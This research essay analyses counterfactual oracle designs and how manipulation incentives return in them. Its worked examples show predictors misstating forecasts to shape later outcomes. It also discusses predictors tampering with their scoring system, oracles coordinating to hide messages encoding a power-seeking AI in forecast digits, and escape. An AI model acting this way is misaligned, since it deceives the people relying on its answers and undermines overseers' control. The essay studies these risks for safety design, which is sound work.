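An impact measure compares the actual world with a baseline world, and the agent can change the actual one. If the baseline is badly chosen, the agent can lower its penalty by making the actual world more like the baseline, for example by keeping a person from eating their sushi. Interference and offsetting are both ways of reducing the difference between the two worlds. Because the baseline is part of the reward, any mistake in it directly changes which actions are rewarded.

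A counterfactual query concerns only one world, and the answer can't affect it. The reward for an erased answer doesn't depend on how similar the actual world is to the null world, so the predictor gains nothing by making them more alike. If the designers choose a bad null output, the predictor's best answer is an accurate description of the wrong world. Readers may misunderstand it, as in the earlier example of the deposit guarantee, but the predictor wouldn't benefit from their mistake or have any reason to make it worse.

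Krakovna and colleagues' definition of interference leads to the same result, although applying it to a predictor is an inference. They ask whether an agent with no task could get more reward than it would by following the default policy. A predictor's task is to be accurate about the null world. Because Armstrong and O'Rourke reward only erased answers, an answer can get more reward only by being more accurate. Changing the null output changes which answer is most accurate, but doesn't give the predictor any control over the outcome.

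The two kinds of mistake also need different fixes. An agent trained with a bad baseline has already learned to behave badly, so its designers have to correct the reward and retrain it. If the null output exists only as a supposition in the query, users can ask again with a better one. But they first have to notice the mistake, which may be hard when the answer looks reasonable.

All this assumes that the predictor optimizes only for the accuracy of its current answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out that asking about another world doesn't guarantee that. Someone who is asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight knows that both are fictional, but may still choose an answer that impresses their friends. A predictor asked about a counterfactual world could likewise choose an answer for the effect it would have on the real world. In their view,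 a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one only to the extent that it ignores the consequences of its answers.

### How the incentives can return

Penalising a predictor for its influence would be the most direct way to bring back interference and offsetting. Developers could estimate the chance of an event with and without the predictor's answers and subtract the difference from its score. This penalty would be an impact measure, and it would make the null output part of the objective.

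Suppose a forecast in March leads a bank to raise more capital. If the penalty compares the actual world with one where the predictor never answered, the stronger bank counts as the predictor's impact. The predictor could reduce the penalty by offsetting this impact with a falsely reassuring forecast in June, after which the bank pays the money out again. If the penalty instead compared the world with its state in March, the predictor would gain by interfering to discourage people from changing anything. A guardrail that subtracts the harm expected without an answer from the harm expected with one also uses a null output in a decision rule, although the rule may belong to a separate program.

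Incentives can also return when there is no penalty, if the predictor maximises its total score over several questions. No source seems to give a numerical example of this, so the following one is invented.

In March, a newspaper asks a predictor how likely a bank's deposits are to fall during the spring. In June, it asks the same about the summer. Each answer has an independent 1% chance of erasure, and the predictor earns a quadratic score only for erased answers. If nobody sees the March answer, deposits have a 70% chance of falling in the spring. Depositors who see the March answer remember it. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that when nobody sees the June answer, the chance of a fall in the summer equals the figure printed in March, or 70% if the March answer was erased.

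The predictor gives an accurate answer in June and has to decide what to say in March:

| Answer in March | Expected March score, if erased | Expected June score, if erased after readers saw the March answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.16 |
| 85% | 0.535 | 0.745 | 1.28 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

An answer of 100% in March loses 0.18 points if an erasure follows. But if readers see that answer, the summer becomes perfectly predictable, which gains the predictor 0.42 points if there is an erasure in June. After allowing for the probability of each erasure, the predictor's expected total score is about 20% higher if it answers 100% than if it gives the accurate answer, 70%. The bank's depositors then withdraw money in the summer because the predictor answered 100% when its own estimate was 70%.

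Let ε be the chance of an erasure, r the accurate answer in March and p the answer that the predictor gives. Write q(p) for the summer chance after people have read p, and V(q) = q² + (1 − q)² for the expected score of an accurate forecast in June. Giving p instead of r pays when

(1 − ε) × [V(q(p)) − V(q(r))] > 2(p − r)².

Making erasures rarer doesn't help. It reduces the expected loss and the expected gain together, and it slightly strengthens the incentive to misstate because readers are then more likely to see the March answer.

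A weaker influence on later events makes the best misstatement smaller, but not zero. The penalty on the March answer grows with the square of the error, while for small errors the gain on the summer question is roughly proportional to the error itself. So some misstatement improves the expected total score whenever a small change in the March answer would shift a summer chance that isn't already 50%. If each percentage point in March moves the summer chance by only a tenth of a point, the best answer is about 72%. If ten later questions depend on the March answer to the same degree, the best answer rises to about 92%.

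Here the predictor uses one answer to shape the reference world of a later question, which is possible because each erasure removes only the current answer. The June question is about a world in which people have read the March forecast, just as the stepwise-inaction baseline includes the effects of an agent's earlier actions. This differs slightly from interference and offsetting, because the predictor isn't trying to restore a reference world.

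Under an all-answers-removed null, the chance of a fall in the summer would be 70% whatever the predictor said in March, because nobody in the supposed world would have read either answer. The accurate answer would therefore be best in both months.

This null is harder to put into practice. With real erasures, the newspaper could reward the June answer only when both the March and June answers were erased, but at 1% each this would happen once in 10,000 cases. Armstrong makes a similar calculation in the comments on *Oracle paper*, his post announcing the oracle designs. Replying to a suggestion that the oracle should assume people will ignore all its future answers, he points out that if each of n answers has a chance ε of erasure, the chance of erasing them all is εⁿ.

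A single erasure can instead cover a whole batch of questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose this as a way of asking several questions at once, with the reward

R = I_E × (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ)).

Here people see either all the answers or none of them. Even a predictor that maximises its total reward for the batch can't use one answer to make another question easier, because it gets no reward if anybody reads the answers. The method suits questions asked together better than questions asked months apart. If the predictor can see in June that the newspaper published its March answer, it knows that there was no erasure and that its June answer can't be rewarded, so it has no incentive to make that answer accurate.

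The alternative is to suppose that all the answers were removed, but this may contradict what the predictor can see. The low-impact paper describes a similar problem. Two AIs can each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid while assuming that the other is off, provided they can't observe each other. But two robots that met while making the same assumption would have to find complicated explanations for what they see, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined.

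A supposed null also leaves the predictor some influence over which questions it gets. Readers choose their June question in the real world, after seeing the March answer. Rubi and Johannes note that a counterfactual oracle could distort its answers to bring about questions that suit its objective, even if every question concerns a world it can't affect. An oracle that maximises total accuracy would do best with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises total error would do best with none. Fixing the list of questions in advance would prevent this, but would also stop people from following up on what they learn.

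### Would a predictor look beyond its current question?

Armstrong proposes keeping every question separate. In *Contest*, his 2019 competition for good questions to ask an oracle, the oracle runs once per episode and must receive its reward by the end of that episode. A commenter on his earlier post imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same manipulative message until somebody reads it. Armstrong replied that the oracle would not pursue long-term goals, because designers choose its reward and can, at least in theory, limit it to a single episode.

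Michaël Trazzi objected that an intelligent oracle would realise that a nearly identical version of itself would face a similar question after it shut down. If it wanted its successors to do well, it would still have a reason to escape. He accepted that an oracle motivated only by its current reward wouldn't care about successors, provided that it considered only what its answer causes. But he didn't see how switching the system off after each answer would make it care only about its current reward.

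Wei Dai had a related doubt about training, and the comments on his post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, discuss which methods would produce a model that looks beyond the current episode. One commenter, Ofer, described a method that resets all of a model's parameters at random whenever it fails an episode and otherwise leaves them unchanged. After a long time, the model that remains is likely to be one that helps itself succeed in future episodes, even though each reset depends on only one episode.

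Paul Christiano replied that such a method doesn't really optimise for single episodes, because it favours models that do well over many of them. He said most commonly used algorithms do converge, at least roughly, on optimising the reward within each episode. He suggested asking whether an algorithm would be more likely to produce a model with a given property. Ofer later agreed that his own argument doesn't apply to gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, but thought it might still apply to evolutionary algorithms.

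Wei Dai expected each gradient descent update to move the model away from sacrificing its current score for later ones. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, was less confident. A model that learns to plan over several steps within an episode may keep planning past the episode's end, especially if its actions in one episode affect the next. Such a model might also be simpler than one whose planning stops at an artificial boundary, so training could find it more easily.

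In the newspaper example, the predictor doesn't know in advance whether an erasure will follow, so if it misstates the March figure for the sake of June, it also does so in the erased episodes it learns from. Answering 100% instead of 70% loses the predictor 0.18 points, which is easy to detect in training, but answering 72% loses it only 0.0008. Training on single episodes should therefore correct large distortions much more reliably than small ones, and it doesn't reward the predictor for the later gain in either case.

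Alex Turner, who introduced attainable utility, questioned whether the score for a single episode is safe, because a physical system calculates it and a capable predictor might find a way to tamper with that system. Wei Dai first thought that a predictor trying to minimise its real error would have no reason to tamper. He then realised that it could also reduce this error by changing the outcome it has to match. He concluded that designers need a predictor that behaves as if it had no influence on the outcome even when it does, and he thought this a rather unnatural thing for training to produce. No choice of null output solves this problem, because the tampering happens in the actual world.

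More recent methods try to keep episodes separate through training. David Lindner, the first author of the 2021 survey of impact measures, discussed one called MONA in an interview on AXRP (2025). MONA doesn't pass rewards from later steps back to the current action, so an agent gets no credit for preparing to exploit its reward later. For predictors, Bengio and colleagues propose never using the effects of released answers as a reward in training. Both methods remove a reason for training to favour planning across questions, but a model could still acquire the habit in some other way.

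A further objection applies even to a predictor that values only its current score. Rubi and Johannes warn that it might treat its own choice as evidence about what similar predictors do. If it distorts its answer to help later predictors, it can infer that earlier ones probably distorted theirs to help it, so the distortion looks worthwhile even though it causes no benefit to the current answer. A commenter on *Oracle paper* describes an oracle that gives a manipulative message because this makes it more likely that earlier oracles did the same and that one of them is about to free it. The choice of null output also matters, because if earlier answers remain in the supposed world, earlier versions of the predictor could have made the current question easier. Removing all of the predictor's answers would remove that help, though answers from other developers' predictors would remain.

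## Earlier answers: remove them all, or only the current one

Once people have acted on a predictor's first answer, a second counterfactual query can either keep that answer in the supposed world or remove it. Under the all-answers-removed null, the predictor has never answered anything, which corresponds to the inaction baseline. Under the this-answer-removed null, its earlier answers stand and only the current one is missing, which corresponds to the stepwise-inaction baseline. Rubi and Johannes make the closest published comparison, between a hidden answer and a world where the oracle doesn't exist, so much of the case for either null is inference.

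### Two estimates for the same bank

Let Y be the event in question, A₁, …, Aₜ the predictor's answers up to and including the current one, and ∅ the null output. The notation do(A = ∅) means that somebody replaces the answer A with the null output, whatever the answer would otherwise have been. The two estimates are:

All answers removed: P(Y | do(A₁ = ∅, …, Aₜ = ∅))

This answer removed: P(Y | A₁ = a₁, …, Aₜ₋₁ = aₜ₋₁, do(Aₜ = ∅))

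Both estimates assume that the predictor gives no further answers. Let pₖ be the chance of Y if the first k answers stand and no others follow. The all-answers-removed estimate is then always p₀. For answer t, the this-answer-removed estimate is pₜ₋₁, and the real chance after publication is pₜ.

In an invented example, a newspaper asks a predictor on Monday, and again on Tuesday, whether a bank will fail by Friday. If the predictor had never answered, the chance would be 5%. Monday has no earlier answers, so both nulls give 5%, and the newspaper prints it. This is high for a bank over one week, so depositors take the figure as a warning and some withdraw their money. The chance would now be 30% if the newspaper printed nothing more, but if it prints "30%" on Tuesday, more depositors leave and the chance rises to 45%.

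| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| All-answers-removed estimate | 5% | 5% |
| This-answer-removed estimate | 5% | 30% |
| Real chance once the newspaper prints the this-answer-removed estimate | 30% | 45% |

The example doesn't specify how depositors would react if the newspaper printed 5% again on Tuesday. They might feel calmer because the figure hasn't risen, or a second warning might alarm them further. The second forecast would be accurate only if printing it happened to undo the whole effect of the first.

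A starting-state null, in which nothing changes after Monday morning, is useless for the newspaper's question. The bank was open on Monday morning, so it stays open and its chance of failure by Friday is zero, as is the chance of any other change. The starting state can work as a baseline for an impact measure, though a poor one, because the measure only requires a state to compare with the actual one, whereas a forecast requires a world in which time passes. The newspaper could limit the predictor to information from Monday morning and let the supposed world run on without forecasts. That gives 5%, but it is just the all-answers-removed null without Tuesday's news.

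### Drift away from the real world

A depositor who opens the newspaper on Tuesday lives in a world where Monday's forecast has already appeared. For this reader, the 30% estimate leaves out only the effect of Tuesday's forecast, which is 15 percentage points. The 5% estimate leaves out the effects of both forecasts, or 40 points. In general, the all-answers-removed estimate misses the real chance by

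pₜ − p₀ = (p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₜ − pₜ₋₁),

while the this-answer-removed estimate misses it by the last term alone.

The sum can grow quickly when the effects are in the same direction. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula, a company's profit after publication is 70% of the profit without a forecast plus 60% of the forecast. Suppose the effects last, so that each year's profit without a forecast equals the previous year's actual profit, and the newspaper prints the this-answer-removed estimate every year. A company that would have made 6 without any forecasts makes 7.8 in the first year, 10.1 in the second and 22.3 in the fifth. In the fifth year, the this-answer-removed estimate is 17.1, about a quarter too low, and the all-answers-removed estimate is still 6.

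Effects can also cancel out. If Tuesday's forecast had calmed depositors and brought the chance of failure down to 10%, the 5% estimate would have been closer than the 30% one. But nobody could count on that, and the supposed world also drifts from the real one in ways unrelated to the question. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong notes that a user whose answers all disappear is likely to become very frustrated. That user's behaviour would then help determine all the oracle's answers.

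If the oracle never existed, there is no frustrated user, but people have a reason to build an oracle. Rubi and Johannes consider ruling this out by supposing that nobody can build one, which makes the world even less like ours. They think predictions about a world without AI systems could still contain useful research on AI alignment, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI.

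How much drift matters depends on the question. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a forum post, imagines asking an oracle already famous for curing cancer for a likely way in which somebody cures Alzheimer's disease. The oracle might reply that its owners will ask it for a treatment. The post suggests asking instead about a cure found "by a group with no access to any AI oracles". Drift matters little for this question, because the chemistry is the same and a drug that works in that world should also work in ours. It matters more when the question is whether a bank will survive, since a bank that survives in that world may fail in ours.

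On Tuesday, the 30% estimate treats the damage from Monday's forecast as part of the normal course of events, much as the stepwise-inaction baseline treats the open door in Krakovna's example. A depositor deciding whether to withdraw money can accept that, but a regulator deciding whether the newspaper should go on publishing forecasts needs the all-answers-removed estimate, which shows that the chance would have been 5% without any forecasts.

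### Removing an answer that is already in the data

A predictor can suppose that an answer is missing either by conditioning or by intervention. If it conditions, it treats the absence as evidence about what else is likely to be true, whereas if it intervenes, it removes the answer without inferring why it is missing. *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (2020) explains that an intervention affects only what happens downstream of it, while a condition also provides information about what happened upstream.

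To see the difference in the bank example, suppose the bank is either weak or sound, with these chances of failure:

| | No forecasts | Monday's forecast only | Both forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak bank (10% likely) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Sound bank (90% likely) | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 30% | 45% |

Suppose also that the newspaper sometimes drops a forecast at a regulator's request, for 9% of weak banks and 1% of sound ones. If Tuesday's forecast is missing, the bank is as likely to be weak as sound, so conditioning on the missing forecast gives a 50% chance of failure. An intervention leaves the chance of a weak bank at 10% and puts the chance of failure at 30%, which is the estimate the newspaper wants.

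Conditioning causes worse trouble when the removed answer is already in the data. By Tuesday, the predictor's data include Monday's newspaper with the forecast in it. A conditional probability is a ratio,

P(Y | C) = P(Y and C) / P(C),

and if C says that the newspaper printed no forecast on Monday, both the top and the bottom are zero. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 proposal that any answer then satisfies the training objective, because nothing in the data favours one number over another. That would bring back the choice among equally correct answers that they want to rule out. The this-answer-removed null avoids the contradiction, because nobody has printed Tuesday's forecast when the predictor answers.

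If the data leave a small chance that the record of an earlier answer is wrong, the probability is defined, but the predictor may explain the missing answers in an unwanted way. Suppose each answer has an independent 1% chance of accidental erasure, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody is suppressing all of them. If one answer is missing, an accident is 10,000 times as likely as suppression. If three are missing, the two explanations are equally likely. If ten are missing, suppression is 100 trillion times as likely, so the predictor will describe a world with a censor in it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes the general point that asking more of a predictive model means conditioning on something less likely, which adds risk.

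An intervention can remove Monday's forecast without contradicting the record. In a structural causal model, an equation determines each variable from its causes and from random background conditions. The intervention replaces the equation for Monday's forecast with the null output and leaves the other equations unchanged. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) quotes an account of this method in which a variable can differ from its actual value "without creating logical contradiction".

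But the predictor still has to decide what to do with everything it has observed since Monday. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) sets out the standard procedure in three steps:

1. Abduction: use the observed evidence to update the background conditions.
2. Action: make the intervention.
3. Prediction: work out what follows from the updated conditions in the changed model.

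Suppose that queues form outside 80% of weak banks and 40% of sound ones after a published warning, and that one formed outside this bank on Monday afternoon. The queue raises the chance that the bank is weak from 10% to 18%. The predictor then removes the warning. A weak bank has a 50% chance of failing without forecasts, so the estimate with all answers removed is 9% instead of 5%. It includes the evidence from the queue about the bank's condition but not the withdrawals that the warning caused.

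The this-answer-removed estimate doesn't require this separation, because the warning and the queue both happened. The predictor can take them as given and intervene only on Tuesday's forecast. Naiff and Goel distinguish the corresponding baselines in the same way. Modeling a world where the agent never acted requires counterfactual reasoning about the past, while modeling a world where it stops acting now requires only causal reasoning about the future.

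Counterfactual reasoning about the past needs a more detailed model, and experiments may be unable to check the details. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that two causal models can agree about every intervention and still disagree about a counterfactual. Suppose experiments show that 10% of large depositors withdraw their money without a warning and 40% do so with one. In one model, the warning only ever adds withdrawals, so a depositor who withdrew after the warning had a one-in-four chance of doing so anyway. In another, the warning reassures everyone who would have withdrawn without it, because they had feared something worse, and frightens others into withdrawing. The same depositor would then certainly have stayed without the warning. Both models fit the experiments, but if the bank would fail without this depositor's money, they give very different estimates of what would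 have happened with all the answers removed.

A method that keeps fewer details avoids some of these assumptions but loses information. The procedure for probability trees updates on the evidence, imposes the supposed change, and then restores the original uncertainty about everything downstream of that change. Removing Monday's forecast this way makes one day of events uncertain again, while removing a year of forecasts makes most of the year uncertain.

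In their 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues treat released answers as interventions, and they require that an intervention on an answer change only the predictor's estimates of future variables. The design also rules out any causal model in which a predictor's answers influence the data that trained it. The predictor can therefore remove all of its own answers without contradicting its training data, which contains none of their effects. At the next training run, however, the developers may use a larger dataset that includes the observed consequences of released answers, and those answers are then in the new version's past. Removing them would take a three-step counterfactual, which the design doesn't seem to provide. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that their formal language doesn't include interventions, and they leave that to later work.

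### Which estimates anyone can check

Random erasure lets people observe the this-answer-removed null. Suppose many banks are in the same position on a Tuesday, and a random device hides 1% of the new forecasts. About 30% of the banks with hidden forecasts will fail, and an automatic system can score the predictor's answers against those outcomes. Because the device hides forecasts at random, a hidden forecast is not evidence about the bank's condition. Conditioning on the erasure therefore gives the same 30% as intervening to remove the forecast, and nobody has to write down a causal model.

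Once someone has read the first forecast, the world with all answers removed can no longer be observed, and a predictor can only calculate what would have happened in it. Rubi and Johannes warn that if nobody can check the predicted outcomes, training may favour a supposed world that is easy to predict over one that is accurate. They also know of no way to train an oracle on questions that resolve in a world without oracles.

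Records from before the predictor's first answer come from a world without its answers, but they become outdated. Another source of evidence is a group that never receives any answers. Such groups are useful in medicine because doctors act on risk scores. If a score identifies a patient as high-risk, doctors may treat her in time to keep her well. A model trained on her record could then predict low risk for patients like her.

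Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose setting aside a group of patients whose care is not guided by a risk score, and using that group to update the score. A larger group improves the updated score but leaves more patients without the score's help. They work out the best size for the group, using a recent risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as an example.

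A newspaper could likewise choose some banks at random and never publish forecasts about them. One random choice would cover every forecast about a given bank, however many there were, whereas erasing each forecast independently would almost never remove them all. But the newspaper would have to choose the banks before its first forecast. Depositors at those banks would also still read forecasts about others, and a run on one bank can spread to others. The group would therefore show what happens without forecasts about a particular bank, not what happens without the predictor. The method wouldn't work for a question about the whole economy, because there would be no separate group to leave without forecasts.

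Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper suggests that developers could gather another kind of evidence by creating small artificial situations in which a forecast affects its own outcome. Including the results in the training data might teach a predictor how people react to forecasts in general, which would improve its estimates under either null. The results still wouldn't show whether 5% was the right figure for this bank.

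This is a serious weakness of the all-answers-removed null. Its main safety advantage is that the predictor can't use one answer to make a later question easier, but to get that advantage after publication has begun, developers have to rely on estimates they can't score.

### A predictor blind to its own existence

A common objection to assuming that a predictor doesn't exist is that it will then make mistakes about many other things, because it is part of the world it describes. It uses electricity and computer chips, its developers could have been working on something else, and its past answers have caused some of the events in its data. A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* argues that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it.

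The queue outside the bank shows how large such a mistake can be. Suppose that, without a warning, queues form at 40% of weak banks and only 1% of sound ones. A predictor that doesn't know about Monday's forecast has to explain the queue some other way, so it concludes that the bank is 82% likely to be weak. It then estimates a 41% chance of failure without forecasts, compared with 9% for a predictor that knows about the forecast. A predictor therefore has to know that it gave its earlier answers in order to remove their effects correctly.

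The objection is therefore strongest against a predictor that lacks this knowledge. Rubi and Johannes distinguish such a predictor from one that understands the real world, including its own place in it, but whose objective is to predict a different world. They expect the second kind to be much easier to build. Removing a model's knowledge of itself would require either very good tools for finding that knowledge inside the model or heavy censorship of the training data, because a model might infer its own existence from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions". They add that removing it may hurt performance. They would still prefer a predictor without self-knowledge if somebody could build one, because it would have no reason to try to influence a world it doesn't know it can affect.

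*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes a milder form of blindness. Its oracle can read about itself in the news and know everything people know about it, but it doesn't recognize that the system is itself. This oracle would know about Monday's forecast and wouldn't misread the queue. The commenter doubts that anyone knows how to build it, and expects the kinds of system suggested in the post to develop models of themselves.

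A similar dispute concerns AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that treats itself as separate from its environment. Critics worry that such an agent wouldn't understand that an anvil dropped on its computer would destroy it. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* reports that Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, doesn't expect this to matter in practice, because an agent can learn about itself by watching its own actions through a camera. If Hutter is right, an agent's blindness to itself is less of a danger to accuracy but also harder to rely on for safety.

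The objection is much stronger against the all-answers-removed null, especially if that null assumes the predictor never existed. Even a predictor with full self-knowledge then has to work out how its developers, its suppliers and everyone who ever read its answers would have behaved without it. Under the this-answer-removed null, it can keep all its knowledge about itself and its past, and only has to leave out the effects of one answer that nobody has read yet.

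But keeping that knowledge could help a hidden agent work out its own situation. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues worry that an agent could do this from clues in a question, even in a system with no memory of earlier queries. One of their safeguards is to leave any mention of the AI out of the question, which is easier if the supposed world contains none of the predictor's answers. A question about Tuesday's bank that takes Monday's forecast as given has to include the forecast or its effects, and either could be such a clue.

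## Later answers, repeated questions and other predictors

The 5% and 30% estimates for the bank both assume that the newspaper prints nothing more before Friday. But a reader who finds no forecast on Tuesday can ask for one on Wednesday, or buy a different newspaper. Suppose the bank's chance of failure is 40% if Tuesday's forecast is missing but Wednesday's appears:

| Tuesday's forecast | Wednesday's forecast | Chance of failure by Friday |
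|---|---|---|
| Missing | Missing | 30% |
| Missing | Printed | 40% |
| Printed | Missing | 45% |

Tuesday's forecast adds 15 percentage points on its own. If the newspaper leaves it out, Wednesday's forecast restores 10 of those points. Removing one answer therefore reduces a predictor's influence only a little if a similar answer soon follows.

### Asking again after an erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke banned operators from asking another oracle a question whose answer had been erased, because the original oracle might anticipate the repeat. Let E₁ be the erasure of the original answer and E₂ the erasure of the repeat answer. The operators want 𝔼[F | E₁, E₂], the expected value of F when nobody reads either answer. But if the original oracle expects them to ask again, it will answer 𝔼[F | E₁], which includes the effect of the repeat answer whenever people read it. If each answer has an independent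 1% chance of erasure, people will read the repeat answer in 99% of the cases where the original is erased.

The size of the error depends on whether the oracle can distinguish a repeated question from a new one. In the experiment, the company makes a profit of 6 without a forecast, and 4.2 plus 60% of the forecast with one. Suppose also that the operators always ask once more after an erasure, which the experiment did not assume. An oracle that can distinguish the two predicts 6 on a repeated question, because no further attempt follows if that answer is erased too. On a new question it predicts about 7.8, because people will read the 6 after an erasure. An oracle that can't distinguish them gives the same figure both times, so its own answer affects the profit it is trained on. Training raises the figure until it settles a little above 10, close to 10.5, the forecast that would make itself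 true.

Rubi and Johannes expect operators to do this, because operators will want answers to all their questions and can rephrase any question whose answer is erased. They see it as one case of a broader problem. The oracle's answers to different questions are logically connected, so a published answer can reveal what a hidden one contained. For example, depositors can infer a good deal about the bank's chance of failure from a forecast of its share price. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the "no prediction" symbol applies to one query at a time, so withholding the answer to one wording of a question leaves the answers to other wordings in place.

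In the comments on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong preferred making erasures rarer to letting people ask again. A ban on asking again leaves one question in a hundred unanswered at a 1% chance of erasure, and one in a thousand at 0.1%. But at the lower rate, the oracle has a tenth as many scored answers to learn from.

### Two rules for later answers

A counterfactual query can follow one of two rules. Either the predictor goes on answering as usual after the missing answer, or it stays silent until the question resolves. In the notation used for the bank, the two estimates for answer t are:

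Later answers as usual: P(Y | A₁ = a₁, …, Aₜ₋₁ = aₜ₋₁, do(Aₜ = ∅))

Later answers removed: P(Y | A₁ = a₁, …, Aₜ₋₁ = aₜ₋₁, do(Aₜ = ∅, Aₜ₊₁ = ∅, …))

On Tuesday they come to 40% and 30%. The rule of silence matches an inaction rollout. Krakovna and colleagues compare two rollouts for an agent. Here, that means comparing 45% with 30%, which isolates the effect of Tuesday's forecast. The rule also has a drawback that Lindner and colleagues illustrated with a jumping agent that never gets to land. If Tuesday's forecast causes a panic that Wednesday's would calm, the rule counts the panic but not the calming.

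Letting later answers continue keeps the supposed world close to the real one. It is also easy to arrange, because an ordinary erasure hides one answer and leaves the rest of the service running. But the estimate then depends on the predictor's later answers. This dependence can be manageable when the question has a deadline. If the deadline is Friday, Thursday's forecast is the last, so the predictor can work out what that forecast would be in each situation, then do the same for Wednesday's and finally Tuesday's. It can't work backward like this on a question without a deadline, such as whether the bank will ever fail, because there is no last forecast to start from.

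Bengio and colleagues allow their predictor's simulated futures to include answers it releases later. They forbid rewarding the predictor for the effects of any released answer, including these, but the later answers still influence the estimate.

Whether to remove one answer or all the later ones too matters most for long-range questions. A newspaper that prints a daily forecast of whether a bank will survive ten years prints about 3,650 forecasts in that time. Removing one hardly changes anything, so the estimate will be close to the bank's real prospects, but those prospects depend on the other forecasts. If the forecasts could settle on either of two self-fulfilling figures, removing one rules out neither figure. Removing all the later forecasts helps to rule them out, but the estimate then describes a decade in which people who rely on forecasts receive none. A regulator might want that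 estimate, but a saver opening an account would learn little from it.

Silence is also harder to test over a long period. The newspaper could make a single random draw and, if the draw calls for an erasure, print nothing about the bank until the question resolves. That would mean a few days without forecasts for a question that resolves on Friday, but ten years without them for the ten-year question, and developers would wait that long for a single score. The rule of silence therefore seems practical for short questions, but for long ones it would have to rely on a causal model that nobody can check for years.

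### When other predictors answer too

Removing one predictor's answer leaves other predictors' answers in place. In the comments on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, one commenter imagined several groups building their own oracles to predict the stock market. Each oracle learns only from episodes in which an erasure hides its own answer. But traders can still read the other oracles' answers in those episodes, so each oracle learns from outcomes that its rivals influenced, and the oracles may eventually make manipulative predictions. Another commenter vaguely agreed but wanted a specific example. The first commenter admitted having no detailed model of how this would happen.

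Rubi and Johannes give a fuller account, in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will see its own prediction but takes into account that people will see the other's, so each predicts the effect of the other's answer. Under the bank-run formula from the earlier newspaper example, if one oracle says 30%, the other predicts 24.6%, the result of publishing that figure. The first then predicts 19.5%, the result of publishing 24.6%, and the next reply is 15.5%. The replies converge on 10%, one of the self-fulfilling forecasts. If the first answer is 75%, they converge on 90% instead. Neither oracle is trying to steer the bank, and each reply is accurate about a world without that oracle's answer.

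They conclude that only self-fulfilling predictions are stable in such an exchange, which holds for the bank-run formula but not in general. In the Covid-19 example, policy makers impose distancing only if the forecast chance of many cases exceeds one half. Suppose one oracle gives a low chance. The other correctly predicts many cases if people read only that low forecast. But if people read only the high forecast, they keep their distance, and the low forecast is correct. The two oracles could contradict each other indefinitely, and the policy makers would have no way to tell which to follow.

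An oracle that predicts as if it didn't exist can produce a similar chain without any rival. Rubi and Johannes point out that if it predicts people will build a replacement, the replacement will in turn predict that they will build another. They also observe that removing one oracle from a large collection makes little difference. A counterfactual oracle in such a collection behaves like an ordinary one if only its own answer is missing.

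The commenter suggested fixing the problem with the stock-market oracles by having them all use the same random number generator in the same way. If three oracles each had 1% of their answers erased independently, all three answers to the same question would be erased once in a million cases. With a shared generator, this would happen once in a hundred, and each oracle could learn from what happens when none of their answers are seen. But competing companies would have to agree on the scheme and on what counts as the same question, and any company that didn't join could sell forecasts while the others' were withheld.

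### Coordination without communication

In 2019 Armstrong raised the possibility that counterfactual oracles could help each other without communicating. An oracle can earn a reward only while its own answer is hidden, but people may be reading another oracle's answer at that time. That answer could contain a message with a design for an AI that would take power and give the maximum reward to any oracle that had written a similar message. Each oracle might reason that others like it will do whatever it does, and so include the message. It could put the message in the last digits of its forecast, where it would reduce accuracy only slightly. Armstrong didn't think oracles would automatically do this. It depends on how they make decisions, their incentives and the precautions people take.

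A shared erasure would block this exchange, because nobody could read one oracle's message while another oracle's reward was at stake. But the oracles would have to be sure that the erasure covered all of them. An oracle that suspected others existed elsewhere could still write the message, hoping they would do the same.

Two oracles could fall into this pattern without either one acting strategically. Suppose one predicts share prices and the other crop yields, and each simulates a world without itself and reports what happens there. The crop oracle's figures might encode the design of a dangerous AI. In the share-price oracle's simulation, people build that AI, and it manipulates the market until share prices encode the same design. The share-price oracle reports those prices, so in the crop oracle's simulation people build the AI from them, and it manipulates crop yields in the same way.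 Each oracle accurately forecasts what would happen if it stayed silent. Limiting the oracles to their current question wouldn't help, because neither is looking beyond it. It is unclear how likely two real systems would be to arrive at such a pair of answers.

One proposed solution is for the oracle to look through its simulated world for any process with the same logical structure as itself and delete that process's output too. This is like a simulation that changes the millionth digit of pi to 7 whenever anyone computes it, so that even the mathematics books in the simulated world print 7. Armstrong's own proposal is partly similar, because his oracle would reason partly about what its own answer causes and partly about the answers of all the systems that reason as it does.

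Such a rule needs a test of similarity. Rubi and Johannes doubt that a clean one exists, because many existing programs forecast the future and even people without machines make self-fulfilling predictions, such as those that inflate asset bubbles. Capabilities lie on a spectrum, so any cut-off will probably remove some harmless systems and leave some influential ones. They think that only a world where oracles don't and can't exist would rule out self-fulfilling answers from interacting oracles. They also think that the counterfactuals developers have some idea how to implement are less safe than certain others that developers don't know how to implement.

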